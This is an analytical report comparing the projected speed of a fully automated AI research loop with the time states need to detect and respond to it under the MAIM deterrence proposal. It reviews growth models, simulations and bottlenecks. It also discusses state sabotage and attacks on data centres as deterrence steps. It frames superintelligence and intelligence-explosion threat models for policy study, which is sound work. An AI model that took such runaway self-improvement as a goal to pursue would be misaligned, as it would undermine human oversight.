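# The Speed of Automated AI Research Compared with the Speed of State Intelligence and Decision-Making

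## Two timescales: automated AI research and state response

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to develop better AI systems. The leading AI companies already use their own models for part of this work, and several aim to automate the rest. If they succeed, progress in AI would depend less on how fast people can work, and each generation of systems might speed up the development of the next. A country that reached this point well before others could gain a military advantage that its rivals could not counter. To prevent this, a rival government would have to discover the project, understand what it was, decide how to respond and act. The outcome depends heavily on whether the government can do this faster than the research advances.

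### From AI research to an automated research loop

AI research and development is mostly a cycle of experiments, which Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. Researchers come up with ideas, such as a change to the training method or a guess about why a model behaves oddly, and choose which to try. They design an experiment, which includes writing and debugging code and collecting data. They run it, often across many machines, and for the largest training runs somebody has to watch for failures and step in. Then they analyse the results and use them to come up with new ideas. AI research and development includes work on making AI systems safe as well as more capable.

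Automation can take over any part of this cycle. Today it is partial, with people directing the work and AI systems doing pieces of it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing almost all their coding to AI. AI systems may also take over choosing between research ideas, which is harder to automate than coding. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025) in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. As AI systems take on more, the remaining researchers may spend their time checking that these systems designed and ran the experiments correctly. Full automation means that AI systems do all AI research and development without human researchers.

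In an automated research loop, AI systems do AI research, and the results improve the systems that do the next round. For example, a model finds a better training method, the developer uses it to train a new model, and the new model looks for the next improvement. Much of the policy literature calls the fully automated version "intelligence recursion", or just "recursion". *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) uses the term only for fully autonomous research and explicitly excludes the AI-assisted research that companies do now. The distinction matters for speed because a cycle in which any step needs a person can go no faster than that person does.

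*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) illustrates what removing the person might do. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. Suppose a developer has an AI system that does world-class AI research at 100 times the pace of a human, and runs 10,000 copies of it, which is easy to do with software. On paper, that is the labour of a million researchers working around the clock. Their argument requires much less than a million-fold gain. If AI progress went only ten times as fast as it does now, a decade of development would fit into a year.

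There are good reasons for the large gap between a million and ten. Copies need chips to run on, and so do experiments. Chan and colleagues write that this shortage of computing power and the difficulty of fitting AI systems into real organisations could dampen the acceleration, and that the empirical evidence for the more dramatic scenarios is limited. Even so, at ten times the present pace, a three-month official inquiry would deliver its findings after what would now be two and a half years' worth of progress. An intelligence explosion usually means AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Forecasters disagree about whether a loop would produce one and how long it would take, with projections from weeks to years.

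### Deterrence and the MAIM proposal

Deterrence means discouraging a rival from an action by threatening a response that makes the action less attractive. This report uses "trigger" for the observed event or condition upon which a state would take or threaten action against a rival's AI project. The literature usually calls this a "red line". *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, lists conditions for deterrence, three of which concern the trigger. The rival must be unable to do the unwanted thing without setting off the trigger, the deterring state must be able to monitor it, and the two sides must be able to communicate about it clearly. The other conditions concern the threat (whether the deterring state has the means and the will to carry it out, and whether the threatened harm outweighs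 what the rival stands to gain) and whether the rival responds to incentives at all.

Strategists distinguish two ways a state can deter an action. In deterrence by denial, the state makes the action likely to fail, for example by arming an ally so heavily that an invader expects to lose. In deterrence by punishment, the state threatens to inflict harm elsewhere rather than block the action, so that even a successful invader would end up worse off. Economic sanctions are the standard peaceful example of punishment, and nuclear retaliation is the standard violent one.

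*Superintelligence Strategy* applies this thinking to AI under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), modelled on the nuclear term "mutual assured destruction". Its premise is that any great power would try to stop a rival from building superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. It would fear domination if the rival kept control of the system, and disaster if the rival lost control. It would therefore threaten to disable the project, and the rival, knowing this, would hold back. The available steps escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and, finally, wider hostilities. Hendrycks and his co-authors predict that states will behave this way anyway, and argue that governments should try to make the arrangement more stable.

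In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney breaks the descriptive half of MAIM into three claims. For simplicity, he assumes the United States is in the lead, though the roles could be reversed, and Russia might have even more reason than China to attack. The first claim is that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. The second is that China would therefore attack American AI development and set it back by at least six months. The third is that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Delaney gives these claims probabilities of roughly 70, 60 and 60 per cent, each conditional on the ones before, so the chance that events go as MAIM predicts is about one in four. These are one analyst's personal estimates. Timing matters to the first claim, which Delaney supports partly by arguing that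 China would notice what was happening before it was too late. If it didn't, its ability to attack would be of little use.

MAIM relies mainly on denial, which makes it unusually sensitive to timing. A state can still carry out a threat to punish after the deed, with sanctions or bombers. Nuclear retaliation works this way, because submarines survive the first strike and can respond afterwards. Hendrycks and Khoja reject the comparison with retaliation. They describe MAIM as preemption and say it more closely resembles the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme before it produced a weapon. But preemption fails if it comes too late, and a state that had already fallen hopelessly behind might also be unable to punish the winner.

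### The four stages of a response

A state's response to a rival's AI project has four stages.

To *detect* is to learn that a possible trigger has occurred. For AI, this means seeing inside a foreign company or a secret government programme. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that reliably observing a rival's progress is harder than the MAIM proposal acknowledges.

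To *assess* is to judge what the signs mean. A surge of activity in a data centre could be an automated research loop, an ordinary training run, or heavy chatbot use. Experts with the same facts can disagree about such things for a long time. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, from the US Army War College's press, describes a meeting of military planners who tried to agree on what would count as an unambiguous warning of war. After more than ninety minutes, they were further apart than when they began. Agreeing on the signs of a fully automated research loop may be harder still, because nobody has ever seen one, while war has centuries of precedent.

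*Deciding* means that political leaders choose a course, which may be to do nothing. *Acting* means carrying out that choice, and this stage ends only when the project has stopped or slowed, which may be some time after the order goes out. Some of the work can be done earlier. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence services and cyber commands already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, even when little is at stake.

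Response time is the time a state needs for all four stages, added together. Warning time is the time between the crossing of a trigger and the moment when nobody can any longer stop the rival's advantage. For a response to succeed, warning time must be at least as long as response time:

warning time ≥ time to detect + time to assess + time to decide + time to act

Warning time starts when the rival crosses the trigger, whether or not anyone has noticed, so every week a project stays hidden leaves less time for everything else.

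Suppose, to use invented figures, that a rival fully automates its AI research on 1 January and its lead becomes irreversible on 1 July, so the warning time is six months. A second state needs two months to detect the change, one month to assess it, two weeks to decide and six weeks to act. That adds up to five months, so it succeeds with a month to spare. If the research loop runs twice as fast, the lead becomes irreversible on 1 April. The second state, working at the same pace as before, only begins to decide on that day.

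The condition matters for threats as well as attacks. A rival that made this calculation and concluded that the other side would always be too late would have little reason to take a threat of denial seriously. A slow state might therefore fail to deter a rival even if no one ever launched a physical or cyber attack.

Military planners have faced a similar problem. In a paper on surprise attack, Cochrane describes the planner's dilemma as deciding how much preparedness is enough, given a best estimate of the warning time available. Planners can use figures on conscription, training, procurement and troop movements to work out how long a country needs to get ready, but they are less certain how much warning it will get. The same is probably true of automated AI research. A government can study its own past crises to see how long it takes to decide, but it can only project how fast a fully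 automated research loop would run.

An inherited idea about warning fits this case badly. *Strategic Warning*, a text on the CIA's website, describes the view, influential in American thinking for years, that warning is a judgment that attack is imminent and that intelligence services will give their clearest warning in the last hours or days, as the evidence piles up. Warning that late can help a country whose forces are already standing by, but it is of no use to a government that needs five months.

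### Triggers on an activity and triggers on a capability

If response time is hard to shorten, a state can try to lengthen its warning time by choosing an earlier trigger. Participants in the debate over MAIM have proposed two kinds of trigger.

A capability threshold is a trigger defined by a model's demonstrated abilities. The appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy* lists candidates, which MIRI quotes: highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. Capability thresholds are attractive because they track the danger fairly directly. A government could justify acting on one by pointing, for example, to a model that can help build a pathogen.

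The alternative is to set the trigger on how a developer uses its models, regardless of what anyone has shown the models can do. The relevant activity here is fully automated AI research, and Hendrycks has given thousands of AI systems doing it as an example of a red line. Research by AI systems can therefore fall under either kind of trigger. A model that could run the whole research process by itself has crossed a capability threshold, but the activity begins only when a company puts the model to work in place of its researchers, for example by running ten thousand copies. A developer might have the model for months and never do this.

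The evidence for capabilities and activities also differs. Capabilities are found by testing, which for a new model is usually done by the developer, while activities leave traces in the way an organisation runs. Chan and colleagues propose that companies track the number of human researchers, how they spend their time, and how computing power is distributed, among other measures, and they think outsiders could estimate some of this from public sources. None of these measures comes with a threshold, though. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) asks what value would indicate excessive risk, and notes that Anthropic has published figures on the role of AI in its own development work but has not proposed a threshold at which they would trigger limits. Delaney likewise calls the start of recursive self-improvement "quite fuzzy and continuous" as a red line.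 MIRI raises a different objection, that full automation is about the latest point at which anyone could react, not an early trigger.

Still, under MAIM's assumptions, full automation comes first and leads to the most dangerous capabilities. In the earlier hypothetical, a rival automates its research in January and is beyond reach in July. If its models first show dangerous cyberattack capabilities at the beginning of May, a state that responds to the automation itself has six months to act, while one that waits for the capabilities has two. If a response takes five months, only the first state can succeed. Waiting is a greater disadvantage if the research loop speeds up as it runs, because more of the progress then happens in the final weeks.

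The drawback of the earlier trigger is that in January the rival's models have not yet shown that they can do anything terrible. The state would be threatening, and perhaps attacking, a research programme because of how it was organised. Does a state that responds slowly have to act on that basis, because proof of the danger would reach it too late to be useful?

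## How fast an automated research loop is projected to run

The answer depends on how fast a fully automated research loop would run, and there are only projections of that. The more careful projections use an equation that economists developed to describe human research, which combines two opposing effects. When AI systems do the research, better software is like a bigger research workforce, which speeds up the work. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more effort.

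"Software" covers everything that makes an AI system better apart from its chips: algorithms, training data, fine-tuning and the tools around a model. Most projections assume the developer gets no new chips. A sudden acceleration would probably come from software, because a developer can use a better algorithm almost at once, while chip factories take years to build.

### The growth law

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) explain the mechanism with invented numbers. In their example, a data centre has room for one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to halve the computing power an AI researcher needs, so after two months the data centre can hold two researchers. Ideas then become harder to find, and the next halving takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months. The halving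 after that takes 18 papers, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Progress slows because the number of papers needed triples each time while the workforce only doubles.

If the second halving takes only three papers, two researchers finish them in a month and a half, and each later round takes three-quarters as long as the one before. Ideas still get harder to find, but not as fast as the workforce grows.

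The general version goes back to a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces how later writers adapted it to AI. Write A for the quality of the software and E for the research effort that goes into it:

rate of improvement in A = c × E^λ × A^(1−β)

Here c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes what happens when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is below 1 they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which determines how long a doubling takes:

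growth rate of A = c × E^λ × A^(−β)

If the workforce stayed the same size, every doubling of A would cut this growth rate by a factor of 2^β. With human researchers, companies have to offset that by hiring. After full automation E is proportional to A, because software that needs half the computing power lets a developer run twice as many AI researchers. Putting A in the place of E, and folding the extra constant into c, leaves

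growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises with every improvement. Each doubling of A multiplies it by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long, which is a fraction below one. If λ and β are equal, all doublings take the same time, and if β is larger they get longer. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research effort, which is why the threshold for acceleration is r = 1. (Ord uses the letter r for the exponent 1+λ−β. It passes 1 at the same point but is a different quantity.)

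Researchers can estimate r from historical data, because r is also the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. In the data-centre example, r is about 0.6 when each doubling of software takes three times as much work as the last, and about 1.7 when it takes 1.5 times as much.

Whether the loop speeds up depends on r alone, but its speed also depends on λ and its starting pace. Eth and Davidson give examples in which λ is 1 and the first software doubling after automation takes a month. With r = 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. With r = 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Even then, software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year, which Eth and Davidson think is roughly comparable with today's yearly gains from software and chips together. A loop that began with a three-day doubling and an r of 0.9 would fit about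 five years of progress into its first year before it faded, so an r below 1 would do little to reassure a rival government.

### Forethought's simulation

Davidson and Houlden put numbers into this equation in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), published by the research group Forethought. Their simulation begins on the day a developer fully automates its AI research, which the paper defines as replacing each human researcher with 30 AI systems that are as capable as that person and think 30 times as fast. This gives the developer 900 times as much research labour as before. The simulation assumes that the developer gets no more chips after that day and never pauses the work to check whether it is safe or legal.

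The authors assume that software doubles every three months before automation, and that automation then makes software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. At the median, the first doubling would take 11 days. They let r range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They also set a ceiling between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude above the starting point, and r falls steadily to zero as software approaches it. They then ran the model many times with values drawn at random from these ranges.

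| Progress, counted in years at the recent rate | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | 57% | 41% |
| 10 years or more | 18% | 12% |

Forethought asks readers to take at most one significant figure seriously, which makes the estimates roughly 60, 40, 20 and 10 per cent. A "year" of progress means a year at the recent pace, from all sources. Because Forethought attributes half of that progress to software, three years of progress in one year means six years of software progress in one year. For scale, it took three years to get from GPT-2, which could barely hold a conversation, to the first ChatGPT, and another three to get to OpenAI's o3. A loop would start from a far higher level, with systems that already match top human experts in AI research. Forethought concludes that progress averaged over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as now and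 might be more than 10 times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast without a radically new approach to AI.

In the middle of these ranges, the loop hardly accelerates. Forethought uses 0.3 in place of λ in the equation above, partly because AI researchers get in each other's way and partly because only some of the progress comes from labour, while the rest comes from experiments. With that value and an r of 1.2, each software doubling takes about 97 per cent as long as the one before. After a few orders of magnitude, r drops below 1 and the doublings get longer again. Most of the speed-up comes on the first day, when the pace jumps eightfold.

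Arithmetic on the published ranges supports this. To fit three years of progress into one, software has to improve six times as fast as before on average, and about 60 per cent of Forethought's starting speeds are above six, close to the 57 per cent in the table. Fitting three years of progress into four months takes an eighteenfold pace, and only about a fifth of the starting speeds are that high. Since 41 per cent of the simulated loops reach that pace in the four-month column, about half of those, or more, must have accelerated. The projections that would leave a rival state the least time therefore depend on progress speeding up further progress, while the more moderate ones need little more than a high starting speed.

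### Where the inputs come from

The evidence for the size of the initial jump is thin. In one survey, five AI researchers guessed that AI progress as a whole would become 2 to 20 times faster, with an average of 5, which Forethought converts to 10 for software alone. When the same people estimated the separate sources of speed-up, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the total was almost three times as high. A simple economic calculation gave 15. An estimate from other interviews, in which researchers said how much they would slow down with a tenth of their computing power, gave 21. Forethought chose a median of 8 to be cautious, and because weaker AI systems may already have made the easiest gains before full automation arrives. This input probably matters most for a comparison with governments, since doubling the initial jump in the model makes the whole process run twice as fast.

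Forethought's value of r starts from an analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI measured how quickly the compute needed to train image-recognition software fell as the number of researchers grew. Forethought then adjusts the figure five times.

| Step | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's figure for image recognition | 1.4 |
| Better software also makes AI researchers more capable | 2.8 |
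| Fine-tuning and other gains after training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| Researchers get no larger machines for which to invent new methods | 1.7 |
| Easy ideas run out between now and about 2030 | 1.2 |

The result is close to the starting figure only because large corrections in both directions nearly cancel. The step from 3 to 1.7 is based on a measurement, OpenAI's slower estimate of efficiency gains at a fixed level of capability. Most of the other corrections are judgments. Without the doubling for more capable researchers, for example, the result would be about 0.6, and the typical loop would slow down from the start. Forethought's range for r is wide for this reason, with about a 40 per cent chance that r is below 1.

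The limit on how far software can improve is the least certain input. The paper estimates that a person's brain performs about 10^24 arithmetic operations while learning over a lifetime, and assumes that a developer needs 10^28 to train the first AI system that can fully automate research. Software could therefore improve by about four orders of magnitude, give or take two, before it learned as efficiently as people do. The paper then multiplies rough guesses for the ways something could learn more efficiently than a brain, such as better teaching material and faster signals. This adds between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude, but the paper cuts the top figure to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. Epoch AI found that training efficiency improved by two orders of magnitude in three years for one older model, and found no example of a much larger gain over any period.

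The three-month doubling time is adjusted from Epoch AI's estimate that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months. Forethought shortens this to six months to include gains made after training, then to three because more capable AI researchers are worth more than extra copies of the old ones. Forethought calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and says it has little confidence in the specific numbers.

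They also tried a version in which the speed-up builds gradually over the five years before full automation. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose from 18 to 32 per cent. They attribute the rise to the values for r and the ceiling, which they had set higher because the simulation starts earlier. The higher figure therefore isn't evidence that a gradual start is more dangerous, but it does show how much the headline numbers depend on the inputs.

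### A tenfold pace in a year and a half

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) reaches a comparable conclusion with fewer inputs. Its larger team includes Davidson and Eth, the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper estimates that if r keeps its historical value and nothing else gets in the way, AI progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

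They take r from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, who compared growth in the number of published papers with improvements in software for three branches of AI. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. Ho and Whitfill assign 90 per cent probability to ranges of 0.7 to 2.1 for computer vision, 0.4 to 2.7 for reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error) and 1.1 to 3.2 for language models, the only range wholly above 1.

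Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that this evidence is weak. Counting papers in one branch of research misses ideas that come from another. Language models, for instance, depend on a technique that came largely from computer vision. For the other part of the ratio, they had only an average rate of software improvement, so they had to assume that progress was steady. They also tried a different measure of effort, based on OpenAI's staff numbers and spending on computing power since late 2022. The growth rates they give imply an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold of 1. This figure doesn't account for a shortage of computing power, which could bring all their estimates below 1.

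The historical r may also be too high or too low for other reasons. Chan and colleagues note that the data come from years in which computing power grew rapidly, and some gains attributed to better software may have come from more computing power, which would make r too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after training, which would make r too low. The equation itself has a track record only in economies that grow by a few per cent a year.

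The estimate of a year and a half starts from the averages of λ and β over the three branches, which are 1.40 and 1.01, so λ−β is 0.39. Each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76 per cent as long. The growth rate reaches ten times its initial level after about 8.5 doublings. Software alone currently doubles training efficiency about every 4.5 months. If the first doubling takes that long and each later one takes 76 per cent as long as the one before, nine doublings take about 17 months.

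The λ value of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by about 2.6, whereas economists normally assume that λ is at most 1, because people who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Using Forethought's figure of 0.3 changes the projection greatly. If r stayed the same, each doubling would take 94 per cent as long as the last, and the tenfold pace would arrive after about six years. Forethought points out that the best historical evidence concerns the ratio r. That evidence therefore supports the claim that a loop could accelerate much more firmly than it supports any particular date.

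Chan and colleagues are cautious in another respect, because their projection starts at today's pace of research. They estimate that OpenAI alone could run about 20 million AI researchers, since it can generate around 10^13 tokens (pieces of words) a day and a model working on a research task for up to eight hours produces about 500,000. Allowing for error, the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of researchers the leading companies employ. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems cost no more to run than current ones. A workforce that large would presumably speed up research from its first day, but the 17-month figure includes no initial jump. In Forethought's median case, research is already moving at eight times its previous pace when the loop begins.

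### Successive doublings

In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) use the same exponents for illustration and stress that they are not making a forecast. They correct for growth speeding up during each doubling. If software starts growing at a rate that would double it in 4.5 months, and that rate keeps rising, the first doubling takes 3.94 months. Each later doubling takes about 0.76 times as long as the one before.

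The table compares these values with those for a loop whose doubling times shrink by the same proportion but start at Forethought's median of 3/8 of a month.

| Doubling | Software compared with the start | First doubling 3.94 months: length | Total so far | First doubling 11 days: length | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 3.9 months | 3.9 months | 11.4 days | 11 days |
| 2 | 4 times | 3.0 months | 7.0 months | 8.7 days | 20 days |
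| 3 | 8 times | 2.3 months | 9.2 months | 6.6 days | 27 days |
| 4 | 16 times | 1.8 months | 11.0 months | 5.1 days | 32 days |
| 5 | 32 times | 1.3 months | 12.3 months | 3.9 days | 36 days |
| 6 | 64 times | 1.0 month | 13.4 months | 3.0 days | 39 days |

With the same r, six doublings (a 64-fold improvement in software) take more than a year in one case and less than six weeks in the other. A government that needed five months to respond would have time for two attempts in the slower case, but in the faster one it would be less than a third of the way through its first attempt when the sixth doubling was complete.

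The sharp acceleration in the right-hand columns comes from Chan and colleagues. With Forethought's median values, each doubling would take close to 11 days, and six would take between nine and ten weeks, which is still several times faster than the left-hand case. The starting pace therefore matters more than the rate of acceleration for the first few doublings. The two starting points also use slightly different units. Forethought counts software as doubled when it is worth as much as twice the number of AI researchers, and it estimates that this happens about twice for every doubling of training efficiency. The gap between the columns is therefore smaller than it looks, though still large.

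Chance in when discoveries arrive would spread the dates further. Li and colleagues replaced the smooth curve with separate discoveries that arrive at random, and calculated when the equation would reach infinity. With their illustrative values, the smooth curve does so after 16.65 months. If progress consists of many discoveries that each improve software by 1 per cent, 90 per cent of cases fall between 15.5 and 17.9 months. The range widens to between 9.7 and 31.9 months if discoveries are rarer but each doubles the software's level. Waiting would not help much, because in this model the uncertainty stays a constant proportion of the remaining time, even for an observer who knows r exactly.

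### Why the equation ends in infinity

Adding more rows to the table would never bring the total past 16.65 months on the left or about 48 days on the right. Taken literally, this means software would become infinitely good by then. Ord says he isn't sure anyone in the field believes this. He treats the date as a sign that the equation must have stopped describing reality earlier, which is how physicists often treat infinities in their models. Chan and colleagues agree that the mathematics stops working there, since some problems can only be solved in order and chip speed is limited.

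A well-known precedent gives reason to doubt such a date. In 1960, as Li and colleagues recall, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted the same kind of curve to two thousand years of world population, and it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That day is now a few weeks away, and the world population is about eight billion.

So the 16.65-month figure is not a forecast, and a government can't use it as a deadline. The equation could still be a good guide to the period before that date. Ord argues that a loop could follow the faster-than-exponential curve for a short time but across a very wide range of capabilities, much as many processes grow exponentially before they level off. The infinity also depends on the particular equation. If the growth rate rose with the logarithm of A, rather than with a power of A, software would still outpace any steady exponential but would never become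 infinite. Nobody has data that could distinguish these possibilities at the speeds in question.

### From days to years

The best-known forecast of a fast loop is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025. Its research supplement, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), starts from a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task as well as the best engineer at a leading company, but much faster and more cheaply. The median forecast, which has wide margins, is that superintelligence would follow about a year later with no increase in the computing power used for training. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by one of the scenario's co-authors, puts human-level AI in mid-2027 and superintelligence by early 2028. Forethought puts the chance of an intelligence explosion faster than this at roughly 20 per cent.

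The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model did, largely because the group now expects AI to speed up research less before that point. The later date would give a rival state more time to prepare, but it does not determine how fast the loop would run once it started.

Earlier writers considered much higher speeds. Forethought's summary says that the philosopher Nick Bostrom was unsure in 2014 how long the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would take but found days or weeks plausible, and that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, wrote in 2013 of "months or years, or days or seconds". Yudkowsky drew on chess programs, human evolution and economic growth, since modern language models did not yet exist. Erdil and Barnett (2025), by contrast, doubt that a loop driven by software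 alone would last for more than one order of magnitude.

| Projection | What it covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky (2013) | An intelligence explosion | Seconds to years |
| Bostrom (2014) | Human-level AI to superintelligence | Days or weeks plausible |
| Forethought | Three years of progress after full automation | About 40% within four months, 60% within a year |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Superhuman coder to superintelligence | About a year (median) |
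| Chan and colleagues | Full automation to a tenfold pace | About 17 months |

The modern equation can produce "weeks", but only with extreme inputs. If Forethought's initial jump is 32 times, r stays at 3.6 and the exponent on labour is 0.6, the most explosive value in each range, the first doubling takes about three days and the equation goes to infinity after 11. In the simulation, r falls as software nears its ceiling, so even this loop would slow down before then. Such speeds remain possible if AI systems discover a wholly new way of building AI, which Forethought's model leaves out, but nobody has the evidence to estimate the odds.

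The entries in the table also have different starting points and endpoints. A company that has just reached a tenfold pace may not yet have anything that threatens another state, whereas superintelligence is a level of ability that, under MAIM's assumptions, a rival would have to prevent. As for the starting points, Forethought thinks that its fully automated research workforce is probably closer to *AI 2027*'s superhuman coder than to its later superhuman researcher, because Kokotajlo and Lifland set a higher standard for judgment about which research to pursue. A state that set its trigger at "full automation" would have to decide which of these it meant, and in *AI 2027* the time between them is part of the year.

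## What could slow the loop, and what has been measured so far

In the growth law, the only thing that holds back a fully automated loop is that ideas get harder to find. A real developer also needs chips for experiments, data to learn from and time to train each new model, and may still need people for some of the work.

### Computing power for experiments

A million AI researchers sharing the same chips as before may spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. Whether this stops the loop depends on how well thought can replace experiments, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, for example by choosing experiments more carefully, but if it is below 1, adding researchers soon makes almost no difference.

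*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates this elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages in that period, and the paper looks at how far the companies shifted from staff to chips. Its first model gives an elasticity of 2.58, high enough for a loop to accelerate. Its alternative model assumes that progress depends on the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Those runs grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimate drops to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

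Chan and colleagues rely on the alternative model when they write that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more computing power as frontier training runs grow. More efficient software would not help, because it reduces the computing power needed for experiments and for frontier runs by the same factor. Under this model, a loop could accelerate only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then set off an explosion.

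The data are too weak to show which model is right. The dataset has only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company spent a third as much on it as on training every year, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. They warn that the alternative estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time. The size of the ratio is also uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs.

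The usual reply is that small experiments can predict what will work at large scale, but in Whitfill and Wu's model this prevents a shortage of experiments only if AI researchers keep getting better at extrapolating. If experiments at a thousandth of full size are good enough, the developer can run a thousand times as many, but if the AI researchers' skill stays fixed, a growing number of them will still eventually run short. Chan and colleagues note that researchers already extrapolate from very small training runs.

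Some improvements also help only on large machines. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, estimate that software for the main phase of training improves 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. A loop with a fixed stock of chips might therefore produce methods that need larger machines than it has.

### Training runs and the effect of a delay

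Frontier training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, and the developer can't use the new model until its run ends. Ord calls the time for one round of the loop the generation time. It differs from the doubling time, which can shrink towards zero even if every round takes three months, as long as each round brings a larger improvement than the last.

Li and colleagues added a fixed delay D between an improvement and its use in research:

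rate of improvement in A at time t = c × A(t)^(1−β) × (k × A(t−D))^λ

Here k converts software quality into research labour. The workforce runs on the software of D months ago, but the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on today's software. If we divide the future into periods of length D, each period's research uses software finished in the previous period, so the workforce is finite and makes finite progress. Only finitely many periods pass before any given date, so software quality remains finite at every date, however large r is.

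The delay rules out infinite growth in a finite time, but growth can still become extremely fast, and a government could run out of time to respond. If r is above 1, the logarithm of A is eventually multiplied by r in every period. With a three-month delay and an r of 1.386, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months. Software that was a thousand times better than at the start would be a million times better about six months later, and a million million times better about six months after that. Software would presumably reach some ceiling first.

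A developer can also avoid some of the delay by repeatedly fine-tuning an existing model or improving the tools around it, though Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this can go. Ord estimates that one cycle of a feedback loop could take anywhere from seconds, for changes to those tools, to decades, for a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology. He expects the very short loops to run out of improvements quickly if the model itself stays the same, because they cover only a tiny part of what makes AI research better. He also thinks the time per cycle will reach a minimum. If each cycle then improved software by a constant proportion, the loop would settle into exponential growth, perhaps at a very high rate.

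### Tasks that only people can do

If people still do 5 per cent of the work at their old speed and AI systems do the rest in no time, research can be at most 20 times as fast as before. Forethought's median jump of eight times requires people to do less than 12.5 per cent of the work.

Full automation, by definition, leaves no tasks that only humans can do. But a developer could believe it had achieved full automation and then find that important decisions still needed a person. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this with two effects of better technology. Greater efficiency provides more AI labour from the same chips, while greater capability shrinks the share of tasks that require humans. The tasks are complements, so a surplus of one kind of work can't fully replace a shortage of another. A developer that only ran more copies of the same model would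 therefore still depend on people.

Chan and colleagues cite a model by Davidson and others in which automation overcomes this bottleneck if it advances fast enough in both software and hardware. They add that nobody has data on which tasks will remain hard to automate.

Automation that works well on only part of the problem can produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt, which could at first look much like an explosion. Suppose training has two necessary stages that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Even if they reduced that stage's computing power to zero, training would still need half the original amount.

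### Data and tests in the physical world

Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. Developers already have a partial substitute in mathematics and coding, where a model can generate attempts and learn from the ones that pass an automatic check. This method suits AI research well because AI systems can quickly test whether a change improves training. It is less suited to biology, where feedback comes from slower and more expensive experiments.

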